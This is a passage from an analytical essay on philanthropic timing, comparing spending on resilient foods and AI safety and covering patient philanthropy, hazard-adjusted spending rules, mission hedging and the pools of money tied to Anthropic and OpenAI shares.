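Denkenberger and colleagues think that, contrary to the common assumption, donors should spend most of the money for resilient foods within a few years, whereas they see arguments for funding AI safety either early or late. They base this on comparing how much each dollar benefits humanity's long-term future.

They use a *Monte Carlo* model, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range and calculates the result. This model uses 32,000 draws. The reported confidence that food is a better use of money than AI safety is the share of draws with that result. They run the model with two sets of inputs, one from Denkenberger, based partly on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and one from Sandberg.

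| Average input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war each year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented by preparing | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of preparing | $80 million | $40 million |

Multiplying the first three rows gives the value of being prepared for nuclear war one year sooner, which is about 0.08% of humanity's long-term potential in the survey version and 0.007% in Sandberg's. Smaller disasters that destroy around a tenth of the world's food also matter a lot in the survey version. Including them raises its figure to about 0.2% but hardly changes Sandberg's, so the two versions differ by a factor of about 25 on the value lost by a year's delay.

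The model assumes that doubling the total amount of AI safety work would prevent an extra 3% of the bad outcomes, on average. It compares spending on resilient foods with the next dollar for AI safety after donors have already spent $3 billion on AI safety. In the preprint's abstract, the confidence that the 100 millionth dollar spent on resilient foods does more good than that AI safety dollar is 86% in the survey version of the model and 95% in Sandberg's. The published abstract of *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022) gives 84% and 93%. For the next dollar spent on resilient foods at the time, when almost nobody had funded the work, it gives 98% and 99%.

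The main reasons to act quickly are that nuclear war could happen this year and that much of the necessary expertise already exists. For instance, a funder could invite proposals from biofuel engineers, who know how to turn plant fibre into sugar.

Denkenberger and colleagues also cite returns of 100% to 5,000,000% a year when the lives saved are given a monetary value. This is a good reason to pay for the work, but it doesn't show when to do so, because a donor can't reinvest saved lives. The stronger argument for paying early is that a finished plan protects people every year it lasts. Waiting a year gives up a year of protection in return for perhaps 5% more money, which adds little to a project that needs only about $100 million in total.

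The prospect of transformative AI makes this argument more urgent, but it also makes the project less valuable. According to the study, advanced AI would either destroy humanity or provide much better ways to survive a food crisis, so the plans would matter only until it arrived. If the plans would otherwise last 20 years and the hazard rate for AI's arrival is a constant 5% a year, they are useful for 12.6 years on average. At a hazard rate of 41%, the average falls to 2.4 years, and each year of delay reduces the expected useful time by a third.

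### What the evaluators objected to

The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, had three experts assess the food study. They gave it overall scores of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100 (Taylor, 2023, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*).

The lowest score came from Alex Bates, a specialist in cost-effectiveness analysis, who thought the topic extremely important but had serious doubts about the numbers. Only eight of the 32 people surveyed replied, and two of those eight had co-written the study. Sandberg's version was in effect a survey of one person, who was also an author. The similar results from the two versions are therefore weak evidence that either is right. The authors replied that Sandberg hadn't seen the other version's inputs, but they accepted that people in such a small field may influence one another.

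Bates considered the cost estimate the most implausible part. It seemed "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could prevent around 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war. The model appears to assume that supply chains survive and producers can switch over smoothly once researchers have developed the foods. The authors agreed that the cost was probably too low and said they had since raised it. In the model, the 100 millionth dollar spent on food is on average three to six times as effective as the one spent on AI safety, so a cost three to six times higher would roughly cancel the advantage.

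The model also applies no discount rate to costs or benefits, which Bates called very unusual in economics. This is a particular weakness for a donor choosing when to give, because the model leaves out what the money could earn in the meantime. It therefore can't show by itself that spending now is better than spending later.

Another objection, made by Bates, is that if the money pays for a single invention, it achieves nothing until the project is fully funded. In that case, a donor with $5 million should give only if others will fund the rest. The authors replied that early research, planning and pilot plants are separate steps, and that cheap early work already raises the chance of success. They are probably right about the cheapest steps, since even a government that had done no experiments would be better off knowing which foods to try.

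The other evaluators were more favourable. Anca Hanea, an expert in risk analysis, found the paper clear but questioned whether the risks from nuclear war and AI are independent. The authors agreed that they aren't, since militaries might put AI in charge of nuclear systems and a war might destroy the factories that make AI chips. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, noted that three of the four authors had ties to ALLFED, which could benefit from the recommendation, but thought they had disclosed this sufficiently.

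Bates concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI risk to resilient foods because of this study alone. The authors said they had never meant to encourage that. They chose AI safety as the comparison because many people consider AI the greatest danger, and they wanted to show that food deserved funding too.

### Preparing for the loss of electricity and industry

The same four researchers built a companion model for disasters that shut down electricity and industry, such as an extreme solar storm, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere or a coordinated cyberattack. Preparing would cost about $40 million. Around $5 million would pay for ten long-range radio stations and 4,000 receivers with their own power supplies. About 80% of the world's people could reach a receiver within a day without a motor vehicle. The rest of the money would pay for emergency plans and for instructions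 on tasks such as making hand tools and treating water. Untrained people would test the instructions in advance.

Nearly all of this has to happen before the power fails, because nobody could order radios or send out instructions over the internet afterward, and untested instructions might not work. The researchers again recommend spending most of the money within a few years.

One version of this model, based partly on a poll at a conference, gives 88% confidence that the last dollar spent on preparation does more good than a dollar spent on AI safety. With Sandberg's inputs, the confidence is about 50%, but the last dollar spent on preparation does only a twentieth as much good on average as the dollar spent on AI safety. The averages differ so much because the value of AI safety money is very uncertain. It often does less good than preparation but occasionally does vastly more, which raises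 its average. A donor who wants to do the most expected good would therefore choose AI safety on Sandberg's inputs.

Both models are about catastrophes other than an AI takeover. The radios might help if a weaker AI system, or people using one, attacked power grids, but the models don't estimate how likely that is.

The AI side of the comparison is also out of date. The food study put AI safety funding at about $10 million a year. It estimated that around 500 researchers would be working on safety by the time dangerous AI arrived, but MATS alone had trained more people than that by mid-2026. Its estimates of AI risk average about 5%, spread over a century. Money for AI safety does more good than the model assumes if the risk is higher or closer, but the next dollar does less good if donors spend well beyond $3 billion. These changes could favor either cause, so the old confidence figures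 are a poor guide to how much each should get today.

The argument about timing doesn't depend on that comparison. A food plan or radio network that a donor considers worth funding can protect people only once it exists, and most of the work takes place before the disaster.

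## What saved money earns and the case for patient philanthropy

Invested money grows little in one year but a great deal over a long wait. The US stock market has returned more than 7% a year after inflation over the past century, a rate that doubles money about every ten years and multiplies it by about a thousand in a hundred years. Philip Trammell, an Oxford economist, uses this growth to argue for waiting. His paper *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) concludes that under standard assumptions patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

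### Why a patient donor can gain by waiting

Investments pay as much as they do partly because most people are impatient and care less about a benefit simply because it comes later. Economists call the size of this effect the rate of pure time preference, the RPTP in the title of Trammell's *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (2018). Suppose savers value $1.07 next year the same as $1 today. If they care 2% less about well-being next year, $1.07 must buy about 2% more of it then than $1 buys now. The other 5% covers the rising cost of well-being. The extra 2% rewards savers for waiting, and a donor who cares equally about people in both years collects it without minding the wait. At that rate, a gift invested for 35 years does twice as much good.

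Land prices reflect the same impatience. In the podcast interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), Trammell says a hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land. Someone who buys a plot and sells such a lease therefore pays about a tenth of the purchase price for the use of the land after the lease ends.

Benjamin Franklin tried patient philanthropy by leaving £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be invested for 200 years. By 1990 Boston's fund held $5 million, more than twice the $2.3 million in Philadelphia's.

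Trammell thinks that if the argument fails, the most likely reason is that people are not impatient in this sense, but demand a high return because later payments are less certain. One reader of the 2018 post noticed that financial advisers ask clients how much risk they can bear but never how impatient they are. Trammell still thought the evidence favoured real impatience, and most economists seem to agree that there is some.

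The bigger limitation for AI risk is that the argument covers only donors who want to raise people's well-being in the year they spend the money. Trammell edited the post to make clear that it doesn't apply to funding research. The price of useful alignment research could rise much faster than the price of well-being, or it could fall. For research, Trammell suggests that early work beats saving if its results speed up later work by more than the investment return, and keep doing so. Some field-building may meet that condition. The 100 mentors in the earlier example grew to 200 in eight years, or by 9% a year, although donors had to keep paying for the training. Trammell counts the right kind of movement-building as a form of saving, so a patient donor doesn't have to keep everything in shares.

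*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* points out that recipients could do the investing themselves. If a donor gave poor people $10 billion today and they put it in an index fund at 7%, they would have $8.68 trillion by 2126. If they would rather spend it now, perhaps the donor should respect that. Trammell could answer that the people a later gift would help have no say in this choice. When funding research, a donor could compromise by giving an organisation several years' money at once and letting it decide when to spend it, since its staff may recognise the right moment sooner than the donor would.

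### The ninefold estimate

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, tried to quantify the benefit of waiting. Its paper *Investing to give* uses the example of Mary, a donor with $1 million who cares about the long-term future. She can give the money away now or put it in an index fund for ten years. The model multiplies three factors: the growth of the money, the chance that it still goes to a good purpose, and the change in what the best available gift achieves per dollar.

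On average, Mary does nine times as much good by waiting, with a 90% interval from 0.1 to almost 40 times. She does better by waiting in 70% of cases. Investment growth explains why waiting is usually better, but it only about doubles the money in a decade, before inflation. Most of the average comes from the possibility of learning. Many of the experts Founders Pledge surveyed saw a meaningful chance that ten more years of research would make the best gift over ten times as effective. Others disagreed, and Founders Pledge itself thought it somewhat plausible that the best opportunities would get worse as more donors arrived.

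The advantage shrinks for causes where people already know more about what works. The average is 2.1 for helping people alive today and 4.2 for reducing animal suffering.

The table adds a deadline for AI, after which Mary's money is useless. It assumes that the original estimate made no allowance for one.

| Chance of arrival | Chance the money is still useful after ten years | Average benefit of waiting | Chance that waiting wins |
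|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 100% | 9 times | 70% |
| Hazard of 4.5% a year | 64% | 5.7 times | 45% |
| Hazard of 12% a year | 30% | 2.7 times | 21% |
| One in three each year | 2% | 0.16 times | 1% |

Waiting does better on average than giving now if the chance of arrival is below about 20% a year. But at 12%, Mary would be relying on a small chance of a very large improvement, and the evidence for that improvement comes from a survey in which experts guessed how much they would learn. Waiting would be a poor choice for a donor who already knows of a good project that needs money.

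### How much to spend each year

A donor also needs to know what share of the money to give this year. Economists answer this with a rule that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928, which Dickens applied to giving in *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate*. The rule treats all the money for a cause as a single fund that earns a return of *r* a year. The discount rate *δ* is the yearly chance that the money stops being useful, for instance because someone seizes it or humanity goes extinct. *η* measures how fast returns to giving diminish. If spending doubles, the value of the next dollar falls to half when *η* is 1 and to a quarter when *η* is 2.

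Call the rate of spending in year *t* c(t). A dollar spent now does an amount of good proportional to c(0)^(−η). A dollar saved until year *t* grows to e^(rt), has a chance e^(−δt) of still being useful, and then does good in proportion to c(t)^(−η). On the best schedule these are equal, because otherwise the donor could gain by moving a dollar from one year to the other:

c(0)^(−η) = e^((r − δ)t) × c(t)^(−η)

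Spending must therefore grow at (r − δ)/η a year. The donor also can't spend more than the fund holds, so all the spending, converted to today's money, has to add up to the capital *K*:

c(0) × ∫ from 0 to ∞ of e^((r − δ)t/η) × e^(−rt) dt = K

Solving this gives the share of capital to spend each year:

c(0)/K = (δ + (η − 1)r)/η

When η is 1, the answer is δ, whatever the return. A higher return makes each saved dollar grow more, but it also makes the fund richer later, so an extra dollar does less good then. These two effects cancel.

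The annual hazard of transformative AI adds directly to δ if money is useless after it arrives. If all other risks total 2% a year, the average hazard of 4.5% over the next five years on Ord's timelines raises δ to 6.5%. Kokotajlo's hazard of 12% for the current presidential term raises it to 14%. The table shows the share to spend each year if savings earn a 5% return.

| How fast returns diminish | No AI hazard | Hazard of 4.5% | Hazard of 12% |
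|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (η = 0.5) | Nothing yet | 8% | 23% |
| η = 1 | 2% | 6.5% | 14% |
| Quickly (η = 2) | 3.5% | 5.75% | 9.5% |

In the "nothing yet" case the formula gives a negative number, because waiting another year always looks better than spending. The same paradox appears in Trammell's 2018 post. It goes away because no fund can forever grow faster than the cost of doing good, since good investments eventually run out or the world ends.

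In the middle row, a fund takes 35 years to give away half its value in today's money without the AI hazard, 11 years at 6.5% and five years at 14%. So even a 12% hazard doesn't mean spending the whole fund at once, because that would also deplete this year's opportunities.

When η is 1, the right share to spend each year is one divided by the expected number of years the money will stay useful. Ord's hazard rises a little until 2038 and then falls below 2%, which gives about 18 such years. Spending should therefore start at about 5.5%, instead of the 6.5% that a steady hazard implies.

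Wiblin found it strange that a 1% yearly risk of extinction would raise spending by only one percentage point. Trammell replied that when a risk is high, there are usually valuable ways to reduce it, and these are a separate reason to spend. Deadly rays from space that nobody could stop would only add to δ, but people can do something about AI risk. If a dollar does twice as much good this year as in any later year, a donor with a δ of 6.5% should spend about 12% of their money this year.

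The capital in the rule includes money the donor will earn and give later. Someone with $50,000 saved and $450,000 in future donations should give 6.5% of the whole $500,000, or $32,500, which is most of the savings. Trammell therefore thinks that giving a fixed share of each year's income is almost certainly the wrong schedule. Because the rule applies to a whole cause, a small donor also has to consider what everyone else is spending.

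### A fund that waits

Founders Pledge acted on its own report by launching the Patient Philanthropy Fund. Its *Introducing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* describes an emergency fund for humanity that started with $1 million from backers including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Trammell sits on the committee that runs it. According to Founders Pledge's *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, the fund will become an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it holds at least $10 million by then.

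The fund now has about $3.25 million in investments, according to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page. It makes one small grant a year to keep its committee in practice. In September 2025 it gave METR $5,393, less than 0.2% of its money, for measuring how quickly AI is improving. If it gave away 6.5% of its money each year, it would give about $211,000, and at 14% about $455,000.

A small fund can reasonably hold back while larger donors spend, and this one also has to prepare for dangers other than AI. But the fund promises to step in at an extraordinary time. If its committee believed the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, it would be hard to justify waiting any longer.

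Trammell accepts most of this. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if transformative AI is coming soon, donors shouldn't pass up an important and fleeting opportunity. If it is more than about a decade away, he thought the answer was unclear. He saw a one in three chance that within five years he would wish he had recommended saving less.

### How saved money gets lost, seized or redirected

Investors have rarely lost everything to a government. Of 23 major countries, only Russia and China seized private assets nationwide between 1900 and 2018, a rate of about 0.05% a year when countries are weighted by market size. Charitable funds may become more tempting targets as they grow. Islamic endowments called *waqfs* came to hold somewhere between 10% and 30% of the property in Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire. They paid for schools and soup kitchens for centuries, but expropriation or the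 First World War eventually ended most of them.

Donors are a greater risk, because people's values change. Trammell's quick look at institutions intended to last suggested that about 0.5% a year failed or abandoned their purpose. For individuals, surveys of people who had promised to give suggest a rate of roughly 10% a year. At that rate, someone who saves in an ordinary account should give away about a tenth of the money each year even if AI poses no risk.

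A donor-advised fund prevents the donor from taking the money back, but it limits what the money can fund. US donor-advised funds generally pay only registered charities, which can do little lobbying. In a forum discussion about when to give, one donor regretted putting a good part of their wealth into such a fund a year earlier, because they now thought the best opportunities were outside registered charities.

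### AI shares and mission hedging

Some donors hope to earn far more than 7% by owning companies that profit from AI. A participant in the same discussion calculated that Nvidia shares, bought half with borrowed money, had returned about 120% a year since January 2021, a fortyfold gain, but warned that the example was cherry-picked. But *Most donors get risk wrong* reports that chip and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in value in July.

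A higher return doesn't always justify saving more. With a 12% hazard, raising the return from 5% to 20% lowers spending from 23% to 8% when η is 0.5, leaves it at 14% when η is 1, and raises it from 9.5% to 17% when η is 2.

The return and the deadline are also linked, because AI shares are likely to do best if AI advances quickly. Suppose a fast world and a slow world are equally likely. In the fast one, the shares gain 80% over the next year, but the deadline has a 50% chance of arriving before the year ends. In the slow one, they gain 4% and the chance is 2%. Compared with a dollar given now, a dollar saved for the year is worth $0.90 in the fast world and $1.02 in the slow one. The average is $0.96, so waiting loses 4%. A donor who averages the returns and the risks separately gets a 42% gain and a 26% risk, and wrongly expects waiting to be worth 5% more than giving now. That calculation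 ignores the fact that the large gains come when the money is most likely to be too late.

Private shares make this worse because staff and early investors often can't sell when they choose. One investor in AI startups admitted that investing first and giving later doesn't work well if timelines are very short.

*Mission hedging* starts from the same link but leads to the opposite conclusion. It means buying assets that do well in the worlds where a cause most needs money. Suppose a dollar in an index fund grows to $1.30 whether AI progress is fast or slow, while a dollar in AI shares grows to $2.20 in the fast world and shrinks to $0.40 in the slow one. If the two worlds are equally likely, both investments average $1.30. If money does twice as much good in the fast world as in the slow one, the AI shares do 23% more good on average than the index fund. If it does half as much good in the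 fast world, because there is too little time to use it well, they do 23% less. The case for hedging therefore depends on having something useful to buy quickly.

The drawback of hedging with AI shares is that volatility reduces long-run growth. An investment that falls by half and then rises by half ends up 25% down. If AI shares had the same average yearly return as the whole market but a standard deviation of 30% instead of 15%, they would grow by only 1.6% a year in the long run when the market grew by 5%. Dickens tested a range of assumptions in *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* and found that hedging usually looked worse than a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. That result doesn't cover donors who buy AI shares because they think the shares are underpriced.

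Owning AI shares may also distort a donor's judgement. A commenter on *AI stocks could crash* describes safety donors who favour a pause in AI development, but only after their shares have risen another tenfold, and whose timelines extend to the date when they expect to be rich. Holding the shares in a donor-advised fund removes the personal profit but not the wish to see the fund grow.

### What a donor learns by waiting

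Waiting to learn more can be worthwhile when the answer could change the donor's decision. Suppose one project is worth 10 if a certain theory about AI is right and 2 if it is wrong, with even odds, and another is worth 6 either way. Giving now has an expected value of 6 whichever project the donor picks. If the answer will be known in a year, waiting lets the donor choose the better project and raises the expected value by a third, to 8. Waiting is therefore better unless the chance of the deadline arriving in that year is above 25%.

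In the forum discussion, one participant used invented numbers to show how learning changes the return a donor needs to justify waiting. In the example, giving $1 to a favourite project today is worth as much as giving it $1.70 in a year. If the donor would fund the same project either way, waiting would make sense only with a return above 70%. But the donor may find something better by next year, so $1.40 that could go anywhere would be as good as $1.70 tied to today's favourite. This lowers the required return to 40%, which is still far above what most investments earn. For a 7% return to be enough, the freedom to choose would have to make each dollar 59% more effective.

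Several people replied that donors learn largely because somebody spends money. In Founders Pledge's model, knowledge grows whether or not Mary gives, which is a reasonable assumption for one donor with $1 million. The assumption fails if everyone waits, because then nobody runs the experiments. In the example above, if no one else will test the theory, a donor could spend a tenth of the money on testing it and the rest on the better project. This plan is worth 7.2, compared with 6 for waiting and learning nothing. Trammell agreed in 2018 that paying to speed up research on priorities might well be better than waiting.

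The donor who regretted using a donor-advised fund saw the regret as evidence for waiting, because their view had changed in a year. Someone replied that the donor had only postponed the choice and had never tried to give the money away. Having to pick a recipient might have led them to the better opportunities a year sooner. Another participant thought a donor who waits a couple of years would know more but have too little time left for new projects to produce results. On the shorter forecasts, this seems right for anything that takes years to build. Small early tests, like those that could redirect research spending, avoid most of this problem.

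A reader of Manifund's reply to MacAskill objects that donors assume they can predict the return on investments and that it beats the return on giving, when both are very hard to model. The reader would instead judge each opportunity on its own merits. That is sensible advice for choosing between projects, but it doesn't help a donor who has found a good one decide how much money to hold back.

### Whether money is useful after a good transition

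So far we have assumed that a saved dollar is worth nothing once transformative AI arrives. Trammell suggests this could be true even if all goes well, because if AI makes everyone rich and solves the world's problems, philanthropists would have nothing left to fund. But he also suggests that AI could help people get more good out of the same resources and make property and institutions more secure.

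Some people go further and expect today's shares to buy part of other galaxies once AI makes them reachable. *On Owning Galaxies* calls this a huge lack of imagination because it assumes present property rights will survive superintelligence. *Dos Capital* adds that governments don't always respect property even in normal times, and that heavy wealth taxes would be one of the gentler ways to lose it. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* describes how money could keep its value. Aligned AI systems would advise existing governments and companies, whose leaders are rich and want to preserve the current system, and the new order would grow out of the old one.

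If saved money can still do good after an arrival, the hazard is a weaker reason to give now. Suppose that half of all arrivals leave money usable, and that in those cases a dollar does half as much good as one spent beforehand. A saved dollar then keeps a quarter of its value on average after an arrival, so a 12% hazard has the same effect as a 9% hazard of losing all its value. With a 5% return and no learning, giving now is still better.

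The prospect of buying galaxies changes the answer even less. One forum estimate divides the world's $500 trillion of assets by the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach, giving at most $25,000 per galaxy. Someone who took the idea seriously replied that about $20 million, invested well today, might buy a millionth of everything reachable, but that the best donations available now would do around 100 times as much good. At that ratio, even if money were certain to keep its use, a 12% hazard would count as 11.9%.

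## How other donors' plans change the best time to give

The spending rule in the previous section treats all the money for a cause as one fund. In practice, many donors each hold part of it and have to guess when the others will spend. A dollar does more good where little other money will arrive in time, so the best time for one donor to give depends partly on when the others give.

### Why early deadlines deserve extra weight

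In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) asked how AI safety researchers should divide their effort between scenarios where AI comes soon and those where it comes later. The answer depends on how quickly the returns to extra work diminish, which depends on how little anyone knows about the problem's difficulty.

Suppose that making AI safe could cost anything from $10 million to $100 billion, with an equal chance for each of the four tenfold ranges. Every tenfold increase in total spending then raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion costs $9 billion and brings the same improvement as going from $100 million to $1 billion, which costs $900 million. The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of total spending, and the value of one more dollar is proportional to 1/x, where *x* is the total everyone will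 have spent before the deadline.

If AI comes soon, people will have had less time to work on safety, so *x* will be small and an extra unit of work will count for more. In the first of Cotton-Barratt's two models, the value of work aimed at early AI (within 20 years of 2015) relative to work aimed at later AI (in the 50 years after that) is the product of three ratios. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied eight estimates of the first ratio and five of each of the others.

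| Ratio | Median | Range | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of early AI to chance of later AI | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 | Both models |
| Relevance of today's work to early AI, compared with later AI | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 | Direct model |
| Total effort before later AI to total effort before early AI | 10 | 1.4 to 30 | Direct model |
| Past work on later AI to past work on early AI | 3 | 1 to 10 | Growth model |

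The direct model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. In this model, early AI is less than a quarter as likely as later AI, but work aimed at it is still about three times as valuable, mainly because much less effort would go into it.

The direct model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do, while Cotton-Barratt's second model, the growth model, assumes that work attracts more work. If someone adds 1% to the work done so far, the total stays 1% higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, 1% more work adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is large or small, so the time left before the deadline no longer matters and the factor of ten disappears. The value of work depends instead on how much it takes to add 1%, which is less for the problem that people have worked on less. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work aimed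 at later AI is about one and a half times as valuable.

The second model assumes that interest in each problem keeps growing exponentially until the deadline, and that only past work on that problem causes the growth. Cotton-Barratt thought both assumptions unrealistic and expected the truth to lie between the two models. That makes the two kinds of work roughly equal in value, and suggests that work for later AI should concentrate on attracting people.

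The inputs are less certain than the medians suggest. The direct model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 with the highest. The result also depends heavily on the logarithm, as Cotton-Barratt points out in the appendix. If the value of an extra dollar fell with the square root of the total, the factor of ten would become 3.2 and the direct model would give almost exactly 1.

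### How much a donor's savings would have to grow

The direct model also applies to a donor choosing between giving and saving. Money spent now helps whether AI comes early or late, while money saved past the early deadline helps only if AI comes late, when it adds to a much larger total.

Suppose AI will arrive in either three or fifteen years, and that everyone else will have spent $40 billion by the later date. The table shows by what factor a donor's savings would have to grow to do as much good as a gift today.

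| Chance that AI arrives in three years | If others spend $4 billion by then | If others spend $20 billion by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 30% | 5.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 50% | 11 times | 3 times |

If other donors plan to wait, even a 10% chance that advanced AI arrives early means that a donor's savings must double for waiting to be worthwhile. If other donors spend quickly, the same donor can justify waiting for an ordinary investment return.

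Better research methods help the saver only modestly, because most of the benefit goes to the field whether or not this donor waits. Suppose Christiano is right that late research is ten times as useful as early research. The saver's dollar is then ten times as useful, but so is every other dollar spent after the first three years. If others spend $4 billion in those years, the total before the later deadline rises from $40 billion to the equivalent of $364 billion. At a 30% chance of early arrival, savings would still have to grow fourfold to justify waiting, compared with 5.3-fold if methods did not improve.

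The model's result depends only on total spending, so a dollar spent in the last year before a deadline has the same effect as one spent in the first. Most fields can't absorb a large sum all at once that easily, which gives donors another reason to spread their spending over several years.

### How much money other donors hold

An estimate from spring 2026 put the money available for AI safety philanthropy at almost $100 billion, most of it in Anthropic shares. Another informed person estimated $40 billion. AI safety nonprofits were then spending about $1 billion a year. Under the rule from the previous section, donors using Ord's timelines would spend about 6.5% of their money a year, which is $6.5 billion on the higher estimate and $2.6 billion on the lower. By that standard the field was spending far too little, although the owners couldn't yet sell most of the shares.

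By the same estimate, the best remaining grants were already several times worse than the average grant, and doubling the field's spending would roughly halve their value again. This agrees with Cotton-Barratt's logarithm, though it is only one person's judgement. If it is right, a donor who waits while annual spending doubles would have to double their money to break even.

Spending on AI safety has been rising. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropy for climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. That implies AI safety received $450 million to $750 million. By May 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to direct around $1 billion from its main funder, Good Ventures, to AI that year, so the field's total may now be well above $1 billion.

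Much larger sums became visible in late 2026. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 18 November at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three pools of charitable money that depend on Anthropic's share price. The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Staff have pledged shares, and the company matches each one with up to three of its own. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their holdings. OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 left a fourth pool, the OpenAI Foundation. At the end of that year, the foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

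| Pool | Approximate value | When it can be spent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | Already making grants, with no end date |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable |
| Anthropic staff pledges and company match | $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion | Some from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

Together these come to more than $400 billion, but very little of it is promised to AI safety. Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it will keep safety research inside the business because that work also has commercial value. Its examples of uses for the fund are large gifts to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers whom AI displaces. An outside alignment group shouldn't plan on getting much of the $74 billion.

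The staff are a more likely source. About 5,300 employees reportedly hold $232 billion in shares, according to Compton's *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (2026), and they have pledged roughly a tenth of it. Many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, though some can act sooner. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that staff, former staff and directors, other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Those shares were worth about $28 billion at the price a few days later. Another 303 million can be sold from 15 December, and three more batches follow by 2 February.

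The founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell all their shares. The AI Futures Project thinks it about as likely as not that AI better than top experts will exist before 2028. If it does, much of the founders' money could arrive too late for anything with a lead time of even a few months.

### The argument for selling AI shares and giving now

Before Anthropic's listing, a widely discussed essay urged people with shares in leading AI companies to sell and to give away most of what they meant to donate. Its central argument is that AI safety donors mostly own these same shares. If the shares rise sharply, these donors all have more to give at once, and each dollar achieves less.

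This effect is strong in the logarithmic model. Suppose 80% of the money for AI safety is in the same shares as the donor's, and their price doubles. The donor has twice as much money, but the whole pool has grown by 80%, so the donation does only 11% more good. If the price halves instead, the pool shrinks by 40%, and the donation does 17% less good rather than 50% less. Expecting AI shares to double is therefore a much weaker reason to hold them than it seems, though a donor may have other good reasons.

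The essay also compares a growing organisation to a growing investment. A group that gets money early can hire sooner, and is then better able to use the large sums when they come. Its best example is policy, where trust between advocates and officials takes years to build. At the time, AI safety advocates were spending only about $10 million a year to influence US policy, while people in the AI industry had announced plans to spend over $100 million against regulation. That gap has since narrowed. Canelakes reports that Anthropic alone has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. A donor who wanted to fund AI policy because few others did now has less reason to, as the essay predicted for donors who waited.

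Anthropic's donation match complicates the advice for its own staff. An employee whose pledge is matched three to one gives away four shares for each one pledged, so an unmatched cash gift would have to do four times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. Such employees should probably take the match first and then make sure the money reaches working charities quickly, since donor-advised funds have no deadline for paying out.

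One reader doubted that money would be the limit. The reader argued that some existing funders could already spend ten times as much without running short, but held back because they were too cautious and bad at expanding. If so, new money may also sit unspent, and crowding will be slower than the essay expects. This is a reason to give now to projects those funders have overlooked, since they may continue to overlook them.

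### Grants that large funders leave to others

Coefficient Giving says it can usually point outside donors to AI safety grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last grants Good Ventures makes. It attributes the gap partly to what Good Ventures chooses not to fund, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy. Other organisations need a mix of funders to be credible. A group working on European policy, for instance, benefits from having European donors.

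Some grantees also want most of their money to come from donors other than Good Ventures. If an organisation will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from another donor lets it accept one more from Good Ventures, so a gift of $100,000 can bring in another $100,000. This works only if Good Ventures was willing to give more and the organisation has a good use for the extra money.

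Coefficient Giving advises other donors, so it has an interest in making their options look attractive. But the mistakes it admits support the claim. It was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more productive, and it was glad that a smaller independent fund had been paying for such work in the meantime.

The advantage will probably shrink as new donors arrive. If it falls from five times to two within two years, a donor who waits until then will need two and a half times as much money to do the same good. The advantage will last longest for organisations that have to stay independent of AI companies, such as the evaluator METR, which can't accept money from the OpenAI Foundation. Donors with no ties to the industry will still be valuable to these organisations after the industry's money arrives, so those donors have less reason to hurry.

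People who favour giving before the large sums arrive think small donors should start new projects and let large funders expand them. Applicants often wait three to six months for a decision from a large funder, while an individual can pay within days. Large funders also tend to choose from existing organisations, so a $200,000 grant that starts a good one could lead to many millions in later funding. Most new projects will fail, though, and nobody seems to have counted how often a small early grant leads to a large later one.

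Donors whose shares are still locked can swap donations with someone who has cash. Suppose one person has $1 million in cash for global health, and another has Anthropic shares set aside for AI safety but can't sell them until May. The first gives $1 million to AI safety now, and the second gives the same amount to global health in May. Both causes get their money, and AI safety, the urgent one, gets it first. The first donor takes the risk that the shares fall or the second donor changes their mind, so it would be fair for the second to give somewhat more than $1 million. Employees can also borrow against their shares. Large funders could encourage early giving by repaying the first backers of any project they decide to expand.

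### Whether alignment or resilience will be more crowded

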